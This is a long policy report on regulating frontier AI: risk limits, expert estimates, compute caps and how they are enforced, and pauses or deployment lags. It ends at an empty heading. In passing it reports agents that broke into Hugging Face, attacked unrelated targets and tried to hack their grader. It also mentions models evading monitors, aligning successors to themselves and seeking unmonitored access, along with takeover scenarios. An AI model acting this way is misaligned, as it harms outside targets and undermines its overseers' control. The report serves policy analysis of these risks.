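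Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, add that the classical methods assume engineers can list the ways a system may fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, their decision logic is opaque, and they can fail in ways that hide the error. Developers can also miss failures in their own safeguards. According to the blogger's guide, Anthropic worsened an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A numerical estimate that assumed the classifiers were working would have been wrong during that period.

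The most detailed attempt so far concerns cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack models, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated these factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI that could complete particular benchmark tasks. Nine human experts answered for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. To scale up the estimation, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models.

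On the ransomware model, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its quantity estimates, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors compound when a model multiplies its factors, so if three factors are each 70% too low, the product is 97% too low. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

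Anterola and colleagues used a similar structure to ask who should have access to a model. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that keeping the added harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public service gives them. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. Most of the other inputs are their own assumptions, but the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. An estimate this rough can only show whether harm would exceed a limit when the result is far from that limit, as it is here. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any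 figure.

### Asking experts

When assessors have no data on the parts of a risk, they can ask experts to estimate the whole risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. If current practices continued, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. For dangerous capabilities, their average estimate was 21.5%, or 12% with pragmatic safety measures.

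These figures depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to institutions. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 4% rise lasting five years would be enough to reach the $100 billion mark. Earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set its threshold at 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. A limit based on such a survey would need a much narrower definition of harm.

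### Safety cases and proofs

A safety case can include evidence that nobody knows how to turn into a probability. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers typically argue that a model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to try. An official still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Safety engineers usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Even a negligible probability then gives an unacceptable result. A limit on expected harm may therefore work for cyberattacks, but for extinction a legislature has to choose a probability it will tolerate.

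A proof would avoid the choice. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small neural network designed to prevent aircraft collisions. As Levy and Perl explain, such proofs get harder so quickly as networks grow that they become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Even with faster methods, someone would have to state exactly what to prove. An engineer can express "never advise a turn towards the other aircraft" as an inequality, but nobody has an equivalent for "never help a terrorist". Proofs about the ordinary software around a model are more realistic. If Northmere could prove that its model's program can't open an outside connection, it could cut the probability of one branch of its fault tree to almost zero, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

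### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggested using risk estimates indirectly, to set capability thresholds, which are capabilities that trigger stricter safeguards when a model has them. A company or government would first choose a risk threshold, the amount of risk it will accept. It would then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that threshold, and test for them. Testers can observe a capability directly, such as breaking into a network, which they can't do with a probability.

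Companies have mostly adopted the second half of this method. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) found that company frameworks often do not explain why they use a particular threshold or how test results relate to the severity and likelihood of harm. Without that link, it is hard to know whether a safeguard reduces the risk enough.

Even a capability threshold can be difficult to measure. Anterola and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for any model that completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, using a fixed amount of computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of 3% to 56%. One success is enough to cross their threshold, but a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues list earlier models that never succeeded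 as below 5%, although ten failures can't rule out a rate as high as 26%.

### A limit of 1% a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. The most ambitious is a direct limit on existential risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access to a company would estimate the chance that its work in a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

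In the group's example, assessors expect AI developed at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task in 1.5 years, with a 75% chance of a takeover in that time. Regulation could reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A risk limit of 1% per company per month gives about the same figure for three companies over 17 months (51 company-months), since 1 − 0.99⁵¹ is about 40%. The full-speed risk is about 2.5% per company per month, so the limit would cut the monthly risk by more than half.

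The group calls 1% "enormously high". Per hour, it is about 14,000 times aviation's limit, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. But the group thinks companies might find that limit extremely difficult to meet, because AI would be changing so quickly. A company might need detailed plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. The company would also have to convince the assessors that its managers would follow those plans.

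Regulators derived aviation's limit from a safety record they wanted to improve, whereas the 1% figure comes from what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone without falling behind. The government could tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules, or relax it if China sped up. The example therefore doesn't imply that a 40% chance of takeover is acceptable.

A monthly limit also has a weakness, because companies that slow down to meet it will take longer and the risk keeps accumulating. The example leaves this out, since its figure of 1.5 years is based on full speed.

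| Limit per company per month | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of takeover, three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 months | 40% |
| 1% | 18 months | 42% |
| 1% | 30 months | 60% |
| 0.57% | 30 months | 40% |

These totals assume that every company always operates at the limit and that the companies' failures are independent. If the failures always coincided, the total over 17 months would be about 16%. A company that spreads the same dangerous work over twice as many months roughly halves its monthly risk without making anyone safer. A law could prevent this by also limiting each company's total risk over the whole period, to about 16% in this example.

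The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks a well-run risk limit would be the best form of regulation, because slowing down is only a proxy for safety. A fixed restriction on computing for research gains most of its extra time early, when AI is less capable, but time is more valuable later, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Under a risk limit, a company with a strong safety case could continue, and one that caught a model trying to align its successor to itself would have a reason to withdraw that model, not just to slow down. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if those were ten times less efficient.

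### False precision, bias and political abuse

An assessor who estimates a risk at 1% may have no good argument against 0.3% or 3%. Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is harder with words like "low". That is a good reason to require estimates, but a weaker one for prohibiting something because its estimated risk is 1.1% and the limit is 1%.

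A year without a takeover will also do little to correct the estimates, since the chance of such a year is 89% if a company's true risk is 1% a month and 74% if it is 2.5%. The AI Futures Project would ideally set limits for lesser catastrophes too. Assessors could also forecast minor incidents, such as how often models will evade their monitors, and the government could give more weight to the estimates of those who forecast well. This would identify careless assessors, though skill at predicting minor incidents may not carry over to predicting a takeover.

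The group admits that companies will pressure assessors to find their models safe, and that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate. Random assignment and public funding would reduce the pressure, as they did in Gujarat, but they wouldn't supply missing evidence. When METR agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Assessors would have no such record for a new model that a company was using only internally, the case where this limit would matter most.

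Political abuse is harder to prevent. Suppose three assessors estimate Northmere's risk at 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.4%. Equal weights give an average of 1.2%, so Northmere has to stop, but weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give 0.9%, so it may continue. Using the same weights for every company prevents some favouritism, but a government could still appoint assessors who distrust a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project concedes that nobody could prove such a judgement was biased, whereas a breach of a computing limit is much easier to prove. A legislature could require the government to choose the assessors and their weights before it sees any estimates, and to publish its reasons for each choice. A court could then check whether officials had followed the procedure, but it would struggle to decide whether the estimate should have been 0.9% instead of 1.2%.

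## How would a cap on computing power work, and how long would it last?

Officials can check a compute cap by counting operations, but the count is only an indirect measure of danger. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Tests of the finished model come late, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that they can't rule out unforeseen dangers.

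Computing power is also hard to hide or copy. As Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human*, software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, while AI chips are expensive and very hard to make. According to the MIRI researchers, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce those processors. The biggest data centres are easy to spot. The largest known one is in Memphis and has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

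### Three designs

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP covers all the computing that goes into a model and its output. The speed limit that accompanies it is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. A system running at the maximum speed would use up the whole total in

10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

The Memphis data centre can run at about 15 times the speed limit. At 40% of its full speed, which is typical for a training run, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days, so the cap would restrict what the largest companies can do with the hardware they have.

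In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including fine-tuning, data preparation and the computation a model does as it runs. For a distilled model, he also counts the training of the larger model it learned from. This covers much of what a training total leaves out, but it excludes discarded trial models, so a company could use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP on experiments and keep only the best result.

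The 2025 MIRI draft is much stricter. It would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which models such as DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, had already exceeded. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but couldn't modify one with more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. That would usually be enough to fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

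The draft also restricts chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and hand over a register of these clusters, which it would update at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The MIRI researchers calculate that 16 of these chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

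The third part of the draft restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the compute they are allowed. Countries would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, lets developers spread training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. The restrictions could last for decades.

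One of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would regulate how each frontier company divides its compute instead of capping the total. The company would have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25% to safety nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. If the required share for customers were 100%, the company couldn't train anything, and the rule would amount to a pause.

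The group wants companies to publish the research they do with their safety share because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the research and give the results to its competitors. But a company may also avoid testing its best methods in experiments whose results its rivals can read. The group would therefore start the safety share at around 5%, allow auditors to approve some redactions, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

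A limit on the share of compute used for capability research still lets that research grow as total compute grows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which a company's compute doubles every six months and quadrupling its research compute doubles the pace of progress. Suppose Northmere now spends half its compute on capability research. The rule cuts this to an effective 10%, which includes the 5% that the AI Futures Project assumes will leak from safety research. Northmere's pace falls by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five). But its total compute grows fivefold in about 14 months, so 10% then equals the old 50% and Northmere recovers its old pace. If better models also make the research more productive, this happens sooner. Officials would have to keep measuring capabilities and adjusting the shares, as the AI Futures Project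 recommends.

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use a model for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier, compared with the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan. The rule would slow progress most when AI is speeding it up most, so people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to object.

### Enforcing a cap

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let authorities halt any training run above a computing limit. It combines restrictions built into chips, records of where chips are and who uses them, and laws on chip production and export. They compare it to taxation, in which the tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

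Enforcement starts with a register of chips. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them, but older ones have already spread around the world, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a government expecting a ban might stockpile chips, or refuse to declare those in its military data centres. The damage from such gaps depends on how many chips are missing from the register and how low the cap is. The table assumes the chips run at 40% of full speed.

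| Unregistered H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

The MIRI researchers think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. A register that misses a few groups of 1,000 chips would be good enough for Aguirre's cap, but each of those groups could exceed the MIRI draft's cap within a month.

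Inspectors then have to check what the registered chips are doing. The MIRI draft provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to check that the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also allow only slow cables between chips. This method is becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research at Google DeepMind in which developers trained models with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. A developer could also split a prohibited run across several sites so that each piece looks legal to the inspectors there.

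The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year of suspected secret sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Controls inside the chips could close some of these gaps. Under "offline licensing", a chip counts its operations and, once it has used up its allowance, stops or slows down until an authority issues a new licence. Chips could also report their location, or block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version, and Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could introduce offline licensing through software updates within a year. But a well-funded attacker might tamper with the software or forge a licence.

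A sealed module with its own supervising processor would be much harder to defeat. It could also attach a running total to each intermediate result, so the final count would include work done on other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this to take several years of research. The simpler version may be enough for companies that want to stay within the law, but two rival governments would be unwise to rely on it. The MIRI draft would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

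Employees may notice violations that inspections and chip-based checks miss. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice to enforce its limits on shares if penalties were harsh enough, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access. Auditors could check, for example, whether a supposed outside customer was really using the model to produce training data for the company, which the group would forbid. Whistleblowers are likely to help least with a small secret project, especially one run by a government that the project's staff fear or support. They will also become rarer if AI agents do more of the work.

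### How fast a cap erodes

Even a perfectly enforced cap becomes less restrictive over time, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, after *t* years a cap of *C* permits what *C* × *rᵗ* would have permitted at the start. To hold capability constant, the authority must lower the cap to *C* ÷ *rᵗ*.

The MIRI researchers assume that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow a capability that would have needed 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was set. Holding capability constant would mean lowering the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

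The newest estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is slightly lower, at about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 log points), with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It combines four earlier estimates. At 2.5-fold, after two years the cap would permit what required 6.3 × 10²⁷ when it was set, and the authority would need to lower it to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ to offset this. Half the weight in this estimate is on the compute needed to run models, which may fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them. The three estimates based on training average about 1.9-fold, but they mostly describe progress before 2024.

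Other researchers think the fall is much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. One way of averaging the levels gives 60-fold a year, while the median is 16-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports individual cases from twofold to 400-fold and calls that method quite unreliable.

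| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | What a cap of 10²⁷ permits after two years, in today's terms | Cap that holds capability constant | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁷ does now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 years |
| 3-fold | MIRI draft agreement | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 10²⁹ | 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 3.6 × 10³⁰ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |

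The estimates differ partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and because models soon score near the maximum on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models over long periods. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the improvement comes from better training data, including answers written by larger models. A small model trained on those answers can look very efficient because a larger model has already done the compute-intensive work.

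Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the *cost* of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which is a different measure from the figures above. Cost also falls because chips get cheaper and sellers cut their prices. And as Tadepalli explains, developers can use more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run, which lowers the cost of each answer but not the compute needed for training. Putting 13 into the formula would suggest that a training cap loosens 169-fold in two years, instead of about sixfold.

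Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second also weakens over time. In Tadepalli's main source, the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test falls 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a system at the limit could do about ten times as much work of the same quality after two years.

Monitoring also becomes harder. If training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, then in three years a single H100 will do what 16 can do now, and the MIRI draft's limit on undeclared clusters would have to fall to one chip. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips also buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 3.7-fold a year, so more people could afford it. Barnett expects compute-based rules to become unworkable if someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

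A cap might, however, slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the progress it measured to two changes: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. These changes help much more in large training runs. In one comparison from the study, which Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If training runs stopped growing, the gains from these changes would stop growing too. Epoch AI doubts that this effect explains all algorithmic progress, since the experiments were small and models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

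Researchers can also develop many new methods in small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of 2025's frontier models might slow it somewhat. The MIRI draft's cap is low enough for that, but Aguirre's isn't.

### Adjusting the cap, limiting research and gaining time

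All three designs let an authority tighten the limits later. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either the United States or China could bring back the old cap by withholding approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit based on cases where a model matches an earlier one's performance with less compute.

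The panel would have trouble choosing a number. Correcting for two years of progress could mean lowering a cap of 10²⁷ to anywhere between 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²³, based on Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year. Developers could dispute any figure in that range. A lower cap for new runs also would not remove the more capable models that developers have trained in the meantime.

Restricting research addresses the cause of the erosion, but it is much harder to enforce and restricts far more people. The MIRI researchers call it "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary, partly because progress can come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

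Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A small group working on a very different kind of AI might also need only ordinary computers. American law already restricts some privately developed information about nuclear weapons, though the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. Barnett points out that watching human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems can do the research.

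Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and perhaps less relevant, but argues that they would give governments valuable time. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency also improves 2.5-fold a year, developers' effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) grows 12.5-fold a year. A cap set at the current frontier would stop growth in actual compute but not in efficiency. By a rough calculation, a capability that would have arrived in two years would then take about five and a half. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it would take about 3.4 years, so the cap would delay it by less than a year and a half.

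These delays would be shorter if AI sped up the search for better algorithms. Tadepalli examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. This would require AI to take over more research tasks and to do each task with less compute, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the data are too noisy for Tadepalli to treat that figure as the probability of such an acceleration.

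The compute in this analysis is what a company uses to run AI systems as researchers. A cap on each training run doesn't limit that compute. Neither does Aguirre's speed limit, because it applies to each system separately and a company could run many side by side. The AI Futures Project's limit on shares would reduce the compute available for such research. In Tadepalli's model, less compute slows the acceleration but doesn't determine whether it can sustain itself. A government that wanted a training cap to gain several years would therefore have a strong reason to also restrict the use of AI in research, for example with the nine-month rule.

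## What separates a slowdown, a pause and a stop?

The nine-month rule would keep a company's newest models out of AI research, but the company could still train and sell them. That makes it a slowdown, a measure that holds progress below its maximum speed without halting it. A pause halts an activity with a planned end, while a stop has no planned end. People use the three words loosely, so it helps to ask which activity a proposal would halt, who would have to comply, and what would start and end the halt.

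### Four activities to halt

A government can separately ban training, release, internal use and the use of AI to build better AI. Suppose a company called Northmere finishes training a model on the day a ban takes effect. If the ban covers training, Northmere can't start training its next model, but it can sell the new one and use it to look for better training methods. If the ban covers releases, Northmere can't release the model to the public, but its staff can use it for anything, including designing its successor. A ban on internal use would stop staff from using the model but still let Northmere sell it. The narrowest ban would cover only the use of AI for AI research, so staff could still use the model for other work, such as drafting contracts.

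A ban on releases does the least to reduce the risk that a company loses control of a model in its own data centre. It also widens the gap between the models the company has and those the public has seen.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. Leicht prefers "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes. A government could limit inputs such as compute, require developers to meet safety standards before they continue, or limit how much progress is allowed at a time. Leicht would combine all three in sequence. If politicians become alarmed before these methods are ready, Leicht expects them to do something blunter, such as shutting down one or two labs.

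A slowdown, pause or stop can begin on a set date, after an event or when AI reaches a certain capability. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now. Waiting for the milestone is risky because by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind.

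### What ends a halt

Suppose one law bans large training runs for six months unless the legislature renews the ban, and another bans them with no end date. For the first six months, the laws are identical. After that, supporters of the first ban have to win a vote to keep it, while opponents of the second have to win a vote to end it. A "pause" with no exit condition is therefore a stop in effect, because like any other prohibition, it lasts until someone has enough power to repeal it.

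A pause becomes a stop if nobody can meet the condition for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy came close to setting such a condition at its highest level, where developers had to prove that their models were aligned with human values.

Conditions that depend on agreement are harder to classify. In *What's in a Pause?*, Davidmanheim (2023) proposed an indefinite moratorium on each dangerous type of model, which an international body would relax as safety experts came to agree that the type was safe enough. How long the moratorium lasts depends on how much agreement the body requires. If each of ten experts has an independent 80% chance of being satisfied, there is an 88% chance that at least seven will be satisfied but only an 11% chance that all ten will. A unanimity rule would therefore make the moratorium close to a stop.

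A fixed end date avoids this problem, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer. A legislature could combine the two by letting a halt expire on a set date unless a named body finds that a specific danger remains.

Some conditions for ending a pause have little to do with safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Companies might then restart when nobody considers it safe.

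### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

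He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend that time on alignment.

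One way to gain some of that time is to wait before letting a model with significantly greater capabilities help improve its successors. In November, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could make much longer. He doesn't want to halt training altogether, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits and he believes companies can build it safely.

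The proposal avoids having to decide which kinds of AI-assisted research are acceptable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code for filtering data, which it has done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period restricts the newest model across the whole spectrum and leaves older models unrestricted. Someone still has to define "significantly greater", though, and a company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that none of them was significant.

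Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Reuters reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining (the initial training on text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is a pause by the definitions above because it has an exit condition, but it covers only one activity at one company, and that company decides when to end it.

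Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. METR's embedded evaluators could find out if they saw the original training schedule and how the chips were used instead.

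### How much time the waits buy

Häggström dismisses the 14-day trial because the delay would be too short. If, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it from taking control, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

The calculation assumes that research makes no progress during a wait and that nothing builds up for later use. It also assumes that each generation needs the help of the one before it, so every wait adds its full length to the schedule. Häggström chose assumptions that favour Anthropic and thinks six generations may be far too many.

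Lifland estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and, for the longer wait, generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The last column shows the results of applying Häggström's method to both waiting periods.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Six full waits |
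|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 84 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 360 to 540 days |

The delays to white-collar automation are only about a third as long as six full waits. That would make sense if, for example, research carried on at two-thirds of its usual speed during each wait, with older models doing the work. (The two methods measure the time to different events, so the comparison is rough, and Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges.)

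In Lifland's model, delaying pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities even less, by a median of two or three days, although Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The company's research continues during the delay, so when the training run starts in January it can use better methods than it would have used in November. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but delaying one training run by six weeks is very different from delaying progress by that long.

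### Nine months instead of 60 days

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule covers every model, however small the improvement. Suppose Northmere finishes a better model on the first day of each quarter. On 1 October, the rule would limit its research to the model finished on 1 January, three generations behind the newest. A 90-day wait would let it use the model finished on 1 July. Anthropic's 14-day wait would let it start using the 1 October model on 15 October.

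Nine-month waits for each of six generations would cause a total delay of less than four and a half years, because Northmere would keep training new models with help from older ones and the waits would overlap.

The longer lag also gives people time to study a model before it can influence its successors. A model inclined to sabotage research, or to make the next model loyal to itself, would first have to go undetected for nine months. Customers would probably use each model before the company's own researchers did, which would reverse the usual order and give society more warning.

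To enforce either rule, auditors have to judge whether a model's work counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. One alternative is a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from AI research, however old the model is. A freeze is closer to a stop than a lag is, because a lag lets the permitted level rise as models age. The group thinks a single country could adopt a freeze only if the level were fairly high.

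In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a colleague judge that limits on research compute are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. A compute limit slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later, so they would ideally use both. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that holding capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (runaway AI self-improvement) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

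More time helps only if people use it, and a model by the economist Li Gan suggests that safety work may matter more than delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowers it by at most one more percentage point. However, the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is of little use for judging a halt lasting many years. The size of the benefit also depends on how quickly safety research is assumed to reduce risk, and nobody has measured that rate well.

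### The letters of 2023 and 2026

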